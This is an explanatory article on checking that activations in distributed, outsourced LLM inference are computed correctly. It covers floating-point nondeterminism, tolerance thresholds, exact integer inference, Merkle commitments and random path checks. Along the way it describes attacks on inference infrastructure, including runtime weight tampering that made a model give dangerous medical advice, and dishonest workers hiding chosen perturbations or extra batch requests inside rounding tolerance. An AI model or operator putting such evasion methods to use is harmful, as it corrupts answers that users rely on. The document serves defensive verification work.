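# Verifying the integrity of intermediate activations in untrusted inference pipelines

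## Activations, inference pipelines and who could change them

A large language model produces an answer by passing long lists of numbers through a series of processing stages. The numbers passed from one stage to the next are called activations, and anyone who can change them can change the answer. Verifying their integrity means checking that they are the numbers the model should have produced. This matters because most people use models that run on somebody else's machines. They send text to a remote service, which runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips and sends text back. Running a trained model is called inference. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the customer sees only the final text and has almost no way to trace the activations behind it.

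### What the model computes

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through its layers. Each layer uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute a new vector of the same length for each token from the vectors it receives. These output vectors are called activations, or hidden states. If hₖ stands for the activations after layer k and Fₖ for that layer's computation, then hₖ = Fₖ(hₖ₋₁). One trip through all the layers is a forward pass. The model then converts the last token's final activation into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a sampling rule uses the scores to pick the next token. The model adds that token to the text and begins another pass.

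Layers also combine information across tokens, through attention. Each layer computes a key vector and a value vector from each activation it receives, and later tokens use the keys and values of earlier ones. The service keeps these vectors in memory, in a key-value cache, until the request ends so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every pass.

The cache divides the work into two phases. During prefill the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache; during decoding it processes one new token per pass. The arithmetic is the same, but according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second because the chip can work on many tokens in parallel. Someone who already has the finished answer can run all of it through prefill, so checking an answer takes less chip time than generating it.

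### One request through five workers

A large model may not fit on one machine, so a service can divide the layers among several workers. A worker is a machine that runs some or all of a model's layers for someone else. For example, a model with 80 layers might be split among five workers that run 16 layers each. Its activations hold 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes. A user sends a 1,000-token prompt and receives a 200-token answer.

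1. The prompt reaches worker 1, which turns the tokens into vectors and runs layers 1 to 16. Each layer's output sits in GPU memory until the next layer has used it. The keys and values for these 16 layers stay in worker 1's cache until the answer is complete.
2. Worker 1 copies the activations after layer 16, about 16 megabytes for the whole prompt, from the GPU to its network card. Often they pass through the host computer's main memory, which is a second place where they sit.
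3. The activations cross the network to worker 2, through cables and at least one switch.
4. Worker 2 takes them in by the same route in reverse, runs layers 17 to 32 and fills a cache of its own. Workers 3 and 4 do likewise with their layers, so the activations cross four links between workers in all.
5. Worker 5 runs layers 65 to 80, computes the scores and picks the first token of the answer. It sends that token, a few bytes, back to worker 1 and on to the user.

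Decoding then repeats the pass through the pipeline 199 times, sending one token's activations, about 16 kilobytes, over each link. A single answer of moderate length therefore requires 800 transfers of activations between workers, and five caches hold numbers derived from those activations throughout the process.

If somebody alters the activations between workers 2 and 3, workers 3, 4 and 5 will compute correctly on the wrong input. Each later layer builds on the output of earlier ones, so the final scores shift and the pipeline may output a different token. Checking the weight file or the prompt would not reveal the change, because both are intact.

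How much of the answer an alteration affects depends on when it happens. An alteration during prefill also corrupts the keys and values that workers 3 to 5 derive from the altered numbers, so it affects all 200 tokens. An alteration made halfway through the answer does not affect the first half.

### Six attackers and causes

Baser and colleagues list hardware faults, misconfiguration and compromised services as ways a remote computation can go wrong unnoticed. Spreading a pipeline over several machines adds other ways, which differ mainly in how much of the pipeline they can affect.

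A network intermediary controls something on one of the links, such as a switch or a relay. It can read and rewrite activations in transit and tokens on their way back, but it cannot access a worker's memory. If the workers properly encrypt and authenticate their traffic, it can do little more than delay or drop messages.

Encryption does not protect against a dishonest worker, because that worker is a legitimate endpoint of the link. The machine that runs layers 33 to 48 can send worker 4 any numbers. Its operator might choose them to produce a particular answer, or might save money by skipping some of the arithmetic and sending an approximation. The machine cannot change what workers 1 and 2 have already computed, but it can ignore their results.

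An intruder who breaks into a server and gains administrator powers controls its software. They can reach the activations, cache and weights in memory, as well as the programs that keep logs and report that everything is in order. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes the security firm Eclypsium's list of what governs a running model: "software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors, and I/O devices". (Firmware is the code built into a device.) Each is a possible way in, and the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, is the easiest. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a breach at the inference company Fireworks among the events of November 2026, and says it hit the company's customers Cursor, Notion and Uber.

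An operator with physical access owns or maintains the machine. The operator can do everything the intruder can, and can also open the case, attach equipment to the wiring between processor and memory, or replace parts. Anyone who handled the hardware earlier could have done the same. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels.

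A provider who runs something other than what was promised controls all five workers, as well as the sampling at the end. The usual suspicion is that the provider wants to save money, perhaps by serving a smaller model under the larger one's name or by storing the weights with fewer bits per number (quantization), which saves memory but loses some accuracy. A provider who misconfigures a server by accident leaves the customer in the same position. Comparing the provider's workers with one another doesn't help if they all run the same wrong thing. Providers in this market do break promises. Nanos and colleagues mention a finding by Dragos that a number of providers were not keeping their commitment to retain no customer data, after which the marketplace OpenRouter delisted 125 such offers. That promise concerned data rather than computation, but customers were no better able to check one than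 the other.

Faulty hardware can change activations without an attacker. At any worker and at any time, a memory cell can lose its value or a chip can miscalculate, and the next layer then uses the wrong result. Osborne recounts an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in GPU memory and cut a machine learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The researchers caused that flip on purpose, so the figure shows how much harm one well-placed bit can do, not what a random fault usually does. A wrong bit in an activation spoils one answer, whereas a wrong bit in a weight spoils every answer until somebody reloads the model.

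### Demonstrations and incidents

On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published research, done with the chipmaker NVIDIA, on what happens to a model when an attacker takes over the infrastructure it runs on. Lyngaas (2026) first reported it for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, and 何 (2026) gives the details in a Taiwanese article, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights while it was running. In one scenario, the altered model assigned a higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

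Eclypsium demonstrated this on NVIDIA equipment but says other makers' hardware is vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. An NVIDIA spokesperson responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block them. Eclypsium sells protection for this layer of the machine, so it has a commercial interest in raising concern. Still, NVIDIA disputed how exposed a well-configured server is but did not dispute that the attack works on an exposed one.

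The researchers changed weights rather than activations, but the result is relevant to activations because both sit in the same memory. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the central passage of the research report, which describes an "integrity gap between the trusted artifact that was loaded and the runtime state". A provider can check the trusted artifact, which is the weight file, as the model loads, but this check misses any later change to the copy in memory. Comparing activations with the correct ones catches such a change, since altered weights produce altered activations. Checking activations therefore detects tampering with weights as well as with the activations themselves.

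Evidence from live services concerns a more ordinary problem, providers who run something other than what they promised. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of its Kimi K2 model so that any company could serve it. Customers soon found that the same model behaved differently from one vendor to the next, and they had "no easy way to check", according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). Karvonen and colleagues cite evaluations in which some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version. This coarse measure was based on the model's tool calls, which are its requests for other programs to do something.

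Much of this had innocent causes. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of users' complaints about odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings. Those settings act on the model's output scores after the last layer, so in such cases every activation may have been correct. Further testing found subtler but widespread differences between third-party services and Moonshot's own. Serving software is another source of variation. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes debugging Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used serving program, to match the official service, which had made thousands of tool calls without one formatting error.

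Moonshot AI responded with a public test suite. One of its six parts uses long mathematics problems to expose key-value cache faults and quantization damage, both of which change activations. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Passing it shows that a vendor's service performed like the original overall on the day of the test, but not that it computed any particular customer's answer correctly.

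Even a developer serving its own model can lose track. In August and September 2025 three separate faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) sets them out:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
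- A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the generation of tokens, for Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September and for two Opus models over a shorter period.
- A latent bug in a compiler, the program that translates the model's code for the chip, upset the selection of the most likely tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to Anthropic's incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), the first of the problems with Sonnet 4 lasted from 5 August to 4 September. Karvonen and colleagues note that some users got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English prompts, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The company attributed the degradation to bugs alone and denied ever lowering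 quality to cope with demand. Nothing contradicts that, but customers could not tell from the output whether the cause was a bug or a cost-saving measure. Even a perfect check on the activations would have missed the compiler bug, because it affected the choice of token, after the final layer.

### What a check has to establish

A computation can be judged wrong only against an agreed specification, which consists of the weights, precision, software settings and input that define the correct computation. Karvonen and colleagues also include the sampling settings and the random seed, the starting value from which a computer derives its "random" choices, because they want to check the chosen tokens as well as the layers. The verifier checks whether a worker kept to the specification. It may be the customer, another worker, an auditor or the provider's own quality team, and it may have far less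 computing power than the worker. Baser and colleagues give the example of a hospital workstation that sends a clinical record to a model in the cloud and must check the diagnosis it gets back, but lacks the GPUs to run the model itself.

A check is complete if the verifier accepts honest work, and sound if the verifier rejects incorrect work, up to a stated probability of error. Baser and colleagues write soundness as a bound under which, whatever a cheating worker does, the probability that the verifier accepts *and* that the output differs from the true one is at most ε. A claim about either property means little without the other, because a verifier can be perfectly complete by accepting everything or perfectly sound by rejecting everything.

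How much a large ε helps an attacker depends on how many answers they need to falsify. If a check catches a wrong answer only one time in ten, ε is 0.9. A provider who always serves the wrong model then has a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about half a percent, of passing 50 independent checks. An intruder who falsifies one medical answer has a 90% chance of going undetected.

Nearly every scheme uses cryptographic hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same value. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

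If worker 2 hashes its 16 megabytes of activations and signs the hash, worker 3 can confirm that it received what worker 2 sent, so a network intermediary cannot alter the activations undetected. But a dishonest worker 2 can put an equally valid signature on false activations. Evidence that activations are unchanged since they were computed is therefore not evidence that they were computed correctly. Evidence that the approved program produced them comes from the hardware's report of which software it loaded, and is only as trustworthy as the hardware. Checking that the activations look normal gives the weakest assurance, because a careful attacker can pass the check by keeping the alteration small.

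Two honest machines that follow the same specification often round their arithmetic differently and produce slightly different activations, so a correct computation can have more than one result. Baser and colleagues define an incorrect output as one that differs from the true output, as if the true output were a single exact value. A verifier therefore needs a tolerance for rounding differences before it can reject anything.

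## When two honest computations count as the same

Suppose a verifier reruns worker 3's layers on the input that worker 3 received and compares the two sets of activations number by number. If it required identical numbers, it would reject honest work whenever the two machines rounded differently, so a rejection would not prove that worker 3 had cheated.

### Why the order of addition matters

Activations are floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of leading digits plus an exponent. This format can hold very large and very small values, but it rounds almost every result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains the effect with a toy format of three decimal digits, in which 1,230 plus 23.4 equals 1,250 because the exact sum, 1,253.4, needs five digits.

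Suppose two machines add 1,230, 4 and 4 in the toy format. Working from left to right, one gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. The other adds the two 4s first to get 8, and 1,230 + 8 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Both machines followed the rules, but their answers differ by 10. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

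The number formats that computers use in practice have more digits but the same problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example with eight-byte numbers and downward rounding. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and summed it after each shuffle. The exact sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals.

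A layer consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each number in the result is a sum of up to several thousand products. The software usually rounds that sum to bfloat16, a two-byte format with eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a tiny difference in the sum can change the stored number to the next value.

### What changes the order

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. It can give each core whole sums, or split each sum across several cores and combine the partial totals. The fastest choice depends on the shape of the matrices, so the software picks the kernel and the division of work accordingly.

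The rounding of a customer's activations depends on how busy the server is, which the customer can't see or control. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. A large batch gives every core enough whole sums to compute, but a small one leaves cores idle unless the kernel splits the sums, which affects how they round.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits every time, although many engineers had blamed differences between runs on GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) does report one kernel, used for certain models with compressed integer weights, in which cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Otherwise, repeated runs on a fixed set-up matched exactly.

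To see how much batch size matters in practice, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The runs produced 80 different 1,000-token answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. From token 103, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two candidates had nearly equal scores, and rounding differences determined which one the model picked.

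The team then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. For attention, these kernels fix the size of each piece of work instead of the number of pieces. An ordinary kernel might cut 1,000 cached entries into four pieces of 250 one time and eight pieces of 125 another, while a batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Serving 1,000 short requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds with these kernels, against 26 with the standard ones. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown, about 34%, for the version in SGLang, another widely used serving program.

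The result depends on the hardware as well as the batch. Tensor cores, the GPU circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices, add in an order that is built into the silicon and differs between chip designs. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that the same function on the same inputs may give different bits on GPUs of different architectures. Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs, changes how the partial sums combine. Splitting a model by whole layers, as in the pipeline of five workers, does not change how they combine. Cankaya ran one model this way on one, two and four GPUs and found no change in the outputs.

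These small differences can grow into large ones. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changes in batch size, GPU count or GPU version can significantly alter a model's responses. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before they answer, because one different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning.

### Measuring the difference

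Cankaya ran the same 1,134-token prompt through a 7-billion-parameter model on seven types of GPU and compared the activations. They matched exactly between two versions of NVIDIA's A100, and between the H100 and H200. The distance was 0.45 to 0.58 between chips with different tensor cores. Whether that is large depends on the size of the activations, so a verifier needs a measure that accounts for it.

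Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, use the relative distance. If h is the reference activation and h′ is the one under test, then

d(h, h′) = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖·‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries.

An activation of 4,096 numbers, each equal to 0.5, has a norm of 0.5 × √4,096 = 32. If a second honest machine rounds 1,024 of those numbers to the next bfloat16 value, which is 1/256 away, the norm of the difference is √1,024 × 1/256 = 0.125, and the relative distance is 0.125 / 32, or about 0.4%. Changing a single number from 0.5 to 0.625 gives the same relative distance, because the measure depends on the size of the difference and not on its pattern.

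The difference between two honest computations varies widely with its cause. When Cankaya moved one model from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, the activations shifted by 1–5%, and the error accumulated through the layers. Single operations differ far less. *TAO* (2025), which bounds the error of each operation separately, puts typical differences between devices at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, so a tolerance that suits one comparison can be thousands of times too wide for another.

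### Setting the tolerance

Verifiers usually set a tolerance by measuring honest runs. The verifier lists the set-ups that the specification allows, runs the same prompts on each, and records how far each run is from its own reference. It then sets the threshold above nearly all of those distances. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, honest work fails one check in 100, so an honest worker that undergoes 50 independent checks has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. To reduce false accusations, the verifier can average over many tokens, require several failures before accusing anyone, or raise the threshold.

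Raising the tolerance weakens soundness, because the test then accepts more incorrect work. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this when they calibrated a test on output tokens, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate. They used honest runs from two types of GPU, with and without tensor parallelism. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, those runs varied so much that the averaged score missed two small faults. One was a slightly wrong temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen. The other was a bug that made the sampler pick at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. When provider and verifier used the same GPUs and software, the same test caught both faults within a few thousand tokens.

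The verifier also has to decide which set-ups belong in the honest pool. In the same experiments, a different inference program, running the same weights on the same type of GPU, produced deviations about as large as those from deliberately reducing the precision of the key-value cache. The researchers left that program out of the main pool. Another verifier could reasonably have included it and accepted a wider tolerance, and the measurements alone don't determine which choice is right.

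Cankaya tested which wrong settings stay within the tolerance when a verifier with H100 GPUs replays work done on A100s. Each figure below is the difference caused by a wrong setting divided by the difference caused by the change of GPU alone. A value near 1 means the verifier can't distinguish the wrong setting from hardware noise.

| Setting that differed from the claim | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
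| Format of the 4-bit weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention kernel | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs in tensor parallelism | 0.90 | not measured |

The last two rows matter to an auditor checking for undeclared work in a data centre. An operator could add hidden requests to a batch, and the resulting change in the activations would look like ordinary hardware noise.

Choosing the smallest possible tolerance does not always help either. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) tested a suite of checks for layers that multiply eight-bit integers. The multiplication in these layers is exact, and rounding enters only when the kernel converts the result back to floating point. Chen introduced five kinds of conversion fault across the 196 such layers of a small model. The suite allowed a difference of one bfloat16 step, the smallest tolerance that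 still lets two legitimate kernels disagree, and four of the five faults escaped every check in all 4,704 test cases. These faults never moved a number by more than one step, so any threshold that accepts honest differences will also accept them.

### When somebody chooses the difference

So far the differences have come from rounding or from mistakes. A dishonest worker poses a harder problem for any check with a tolerance, and the argument runs as follows:

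1. Honest machines produce slightly different activations, so a check that covers mixed hardware must accept small differences.
2. A dishonest worker can choose which small difference to send.
3. A chosen difference need not be as harmless as a random one of the same size.

If all three hold, a check can work exactly as its designer intended and still accept activations that spoil the answer.

The measurements above establish the first premise, at least for verifiers that don't control the hardware. The second premise holds because the worker can send any numbers to the next worker in the pipeline.

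Rounding errors are small and undirected, so their effects on later layers largely cancel and most answers stay the same. The effects of a deliberately chosen difference need not cancel, and relative distance can't distinguish it from rounding error because it measures only size. Shi and colleagues found that existing activation checks often accepted such tampering or failed to identify the responsible worker.

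The argument has less force against a provider who only wants to save money. Such a provider saves by doing less arithmetic, which tends to produce differences well above the noise, as the weight-format row in the table suggests. To stay within the tolerance on purpose, the provider would generally have to compute the correct activations, which would use up the saving. A worker who wants to corrupt answers does not need to save money. Designers could narrow the tolerance by requiring identical hardware, but Shi and colleagues observe that existing checks usually favour completeness and treat anything within the honest range as benign.

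### Making honest machines agree exactly

The more radical option is to remove the tolerance and require every honest machine to produce the same bits, so that the verifier can reject any difference. The specification then has to fix the arithmetic as well as the weights, because the weights alone don't determine how a network behaves. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the additions, and none of the tools they tested for proving properties of networks detected this.

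One way to make honest computations match exactly is to keep the ordinary fast kernels and record everything that affects rounding. Cankaya lists the GPU model, the exact weights, the way the model is split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each pass. Only the batch size changes during operation, and recording it takes one integer per pass. A verifier with the same equipment can then reproduce the activations bit for bit, so it no longer mistakes the effects of hidden requests in a batch for numerical noise if those requests alter the rounding.

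A verifier without the same GPU can imitate that GPU's rounding in software. Cankaya's emulator, which runs on ordinary processors, matched all 71 million intermediate values for an attention block of Qwen3-4B on an A100. It also reproduced the complete model on two short prompts. *Hawkeye* (2026) applies the same approach to individual matrix multiplications, and its simulators matched real GPUs on 100,000 random 16-by-16 cases. Cankaya's emulator covers only NVIDIA chips, and at a length of 100 tokens it failed on an H100 where NVIDIA's library had switched to a proprietary kernel.

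Deterministic kernels offer another way to make honest computations match, but they don't work in every setting. Thinking Machines Lab says that its kernels' results can still change with the GPU or the software version. Even on a single GPU, the production versions don't cover every case. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the final scores from the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under different batch sizes, prompt divisions and uses of the cache. vLLM's mode matched on all 784 comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B every production mode tested showed mismatches in every category.

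One of those categories matters for replay because a worker generates its answer one token at a time, while a verifier would rather run the finished answer through prefill, which is faster. When the two methods were compared on Gemma, vLLM's deterministic mode matched on 5 of 384 pairs with one attention kernel and on 192 with another. A verifier who required exact equality would have rejected honest work from the same program on the same chip.

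Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, and used machine-checked proofs to show that batching and caching cannot change its scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. On an H200 it generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than the default modes. The guarantee applies to one fixed platform and covers consistency rather than correctness, since an engine can return the same wrong scores every time.

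Different chips produce identical results only if their operations add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (2025) includes a library of operations that do this, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses the same approach for a whole training run, with identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, two families of CPU and Apple's chips. These operations can't use the orders that each chip handles fastest.

### Exact integer inference

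Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because adding whole numbers involves no rounding as long as the sum stays within range, so the order makes no difference. Chen used this for the eight-bit layers described above by requiring every scaling factor to be a power of two. In binary floating point, multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent and normally causes no rounding. Two kernels that had agreed on 8 of 196 layers then agreed on all 196, and models of 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters gave identical answers with either kernel on all eight test prompts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by between −0.28% and +0.48%. All the tests ran on one type of graphics card, so they show agreement between kernels but not between chips.

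Karim's *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (November 2026) removes floating point from the entire forward pass. Its program, tritify, stores each weight as an integer of about 19 bits, with a shared scaling factor that is itself a pair of integers. It accumulates sums in integers wide enough never to overflow, and rounds by a fixed rule when it reduces a result to a smaller range. It replaces functions such as exponentials, which different chips approximate differently, with precomputed lookup tables.

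With floating point, a rounding difference of even one bit changes the whole hash, so comparing hashes can't distinguish honest rounding from cheating. Exact integer arithmetic makes the hash a useful test because honest machines produce the same one. The worker sends a short hash, the verifier recomputes the activations and compares, and any mismatch means that one side departed from the specification. The verifier no longer has to calibrate a threshold, so an attacker has no permitted difference to exploit.

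Karim tested this on progressively larger models:

- Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, gave the same hash on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor.
- OLMoE-1B-7B gave the single-machine hash when six computers in three locations shared the work, two of them Raspberry Pis.
- GLM-4.5-Air, with 107 billion parameters, ran across three machines, none of which could hold the whole model in memory. The hashes matched a single-machine reference at all 46 layers.

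The integer computation closely matched ordinary floating point. On a 512-token test, the smallest model picked the same top token at all but three positions, which were near-ties. For GLM-4.5-Air, Karim could compare only the first 16 layers, where the integer activations pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the floating-point ones. The weak point is speed, and Karim doesn't claim any advantage over floating point there. A 512-token pass through the half-billion-parameter model took 11.4 seconds, and GLM-4.5-Air took more than ten minutes in total to read a 21-token prompt and return a seven-token answer over the network.

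The method's output also depends on scheduling. It scales activations by the largest value in each group it processes, so grouping the tokens differently can change the integers. On the smallest model, prefill and token-by-token decoding of the same text gave different bits, although every top token stayed the same. A verifier therefore can't use fast prefill to check a hash that an honest worker produced during decoding, and has to repeat the worker's schedule. According to Karim, a separate project, DetLLM, has solved this for a model with 0.6 billion parameters by scaling differently. DetLLM also produced the same hash for that model on two NVIDIA GPU architectures and on AMD, Intel and Apple processors. With tritify, whole language models have so far matched only across CPUs, and agreement between CPU and GPU is limited to a single matrix multiplication.

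Every match in these experiments came from honest machines. To check a worker that might be dishonest, the verifier would have to recompute either everything, which defeats the purpose of outsourcing the work, or a random part of it. Karim leaves open how to choose that part and how to stop the worker from changing its intermediate results once it learns which ones the verifier will check.

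## Committing to activations and opening a random few

A verifier that can recompute only part of the work must choose that part after the worker has finished, because a worker who knew the choice beforehand would do only that part honestly. The verifier must also stop the worker from changing its intermediate results after learning the choice. It can do this with a commitment, a short value that fixes a large set of data so that anyone can later check part of the data against it.

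### What a signature settles

In the five-worker pipeline, a signature from worker 2 shows worker 3 that the activations are the ones worker 2 sent, but not that they are correct.

An authenticated connection gives the same assurance. Workers 2 and 3 agree on a secret key when they connect, and worker 2 attaches to each message a short tag computed from the key and every bit of the message. A switch on the link doesn't have the key, so it can't compute a valid tag for altered activations, and worker 3 discards the message. Worker 3 can also show a signature to a third party as evidence that worker 2 sent the message, but a tag isn't evidence of this because either worker could have made it. With either method, the message must include the request's identifier and the message's place in the sequence, or the switch could deliver a genuine message from an earlier request.

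If worker 2 sends false activations, its signature ties it to them, but this only helps if somebody discovers that they are false.

### A Merkle tree with eight blocks

If worker 2 committed to its activations by publishing a single hash of all 16 megabytes, the verifier would need all 16 megabytes to check any part of them. A Merkle tree arranges hashes in a way that avoids this.

Suppose worker 2 splits the activations for the 1,000-token prompt into eight blocks, B₁ to B₈, each covering 125 tokens and about two megabytes in size. H is a hash function with a 32-byte output.

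1. Worker 2 hashes each block, which gives h₁ = H(B₁) and so on up to h₈.
2. It hashes these in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ and h₇₈.
3. It pairs the results again: h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈).
4. It computes the root, R = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈), and publishes those 32 bytes.

The verifier now asks for block 3. Worker 2 opens it by sending B₃ with three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The verifier hashes B₃ to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals R, B₃ is the block worker 2 committed to. Worker 2 does not send the other seven blocks.

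If worker 2 changes block 3 after publishing R, the hash of the new block differs from h₃, so every hash above it differs too and the verifier does not get R. To make the verifier still get R, worker 2 would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do. Swapping blocks 3 and 4 also fails, because each hash has a fixed place in the calculation. Doubling the number of blocks adds only one hash to each opening, so a million blocks need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

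If worker 2 falsified block 3 before building the tree, every step would still succeed, because R would commit the worker to the false block. An opened block therefore shows only that the worker has not changed the block since publishing the root.

The hashes in the tree also need to cover more than the activations. In the protocol from *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider hashes each entry together with the model's identifier, the layer, the hashes of the prompt and the answer, a one-time number and its own public key, so it can't answer a challenge about one request with a tree it built honestly for another. To keep the entries small, the provider first runs each activation through a public sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a mixture of a few features, and stores the 32 strongest.

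### Following a path from the answer to the prompt

Once a worker has committed, the verifier can test whether the opened numbers follow from one another. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, built a protocol on this idea. They treat each entry of an activation as a neuron, whose parents are the entries of the previous layer that feed into it. The value of neuron j is

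aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where the sum runs over the parents, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from parent i, and φ is a fixed function. Anyone who has the parents' values and the true weights can check one neuron with one weighted sum. The protocol runs as follows:

1. After training, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The protocol assumes that the developer computed it correctly.
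2. The server runs the model on the customer's prompt, commits to all the activations, and sends the commitment with the answer.
3. The customer, as verifier, sends a random number.
4. That number selects a path. It starts at a random neuron in the output layer, moves to a random parent of that neuron, and continues one layer at a time to the input.
5. For every neuron on the path, the server opens its value, the values of all its parents and the weights on the connections.
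6. The customer checks the openings against the two commitments, recomputes each neuron on the path, and accepts only if every one agrees.

The researchers first tried a simpler method, picking neurons at random from anywhere in the network and checking each one against its parents. This often accepted wrong answers. Two related models compute almost the same things in their early layers and diverge later, so a check in an early layer usually passes even when the output is wrong. When the researchers compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, the average difference between activations was 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the prompt, the only part of the computation that the customer already knows and the server can't invent.

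In a test of the protocol with Llama-2-7B on a desktop computer with one RTX 3090 graphics card, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to 192 arrays of activations covering 64 tokens each, and the customer took 12.44 milliseconds to verify. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes. Half of that is weights, which the server has to send because the customer holds only a commitment to the model. zkLLM, which proves every step of the computation cryptographically, took 388 seconds on the same machine, but its proof is only 183 kilobytes.

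The server has to reveal the opened weights and activations, so a provider that wants to keep its model secret can't use the protocol. The protocol also needs a live exchange. The usual way to avoid one is to have the server derive the random number by hashing its own commitment, but a cheating server could then keep making trivial changes to the commitment until the hash selected a path that missed the fault. Anchuri and colleagues regard a safe version without the exchange as an open problem.

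### A substituted model and a forged one

The formal guarantee covers a server that runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's activations, such as a provider that quietly serves a cheaper model without trying to forge the evidence. The guarantee requires that models with clearly different outputs have clearly different activations, except with some small probability ε₁, and that the path check detect such a difference, except with probability ε₂. The server then goes undetected with probability at most ε₁ + ε₂.

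Only experiments can show whether the conditions hold for real models. One experiment used two image classifiers of the same design, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths for each, the average difference along a path never fell below 0.070. Another compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5%, on 25 sequences and found a difference in every block. Neither experiment tested a quantized copy of the same model, which a provider who wants to save money is likely to use. The researchers argue that the protocol would catch such a copy as long as its outputs differ enough from the original's.

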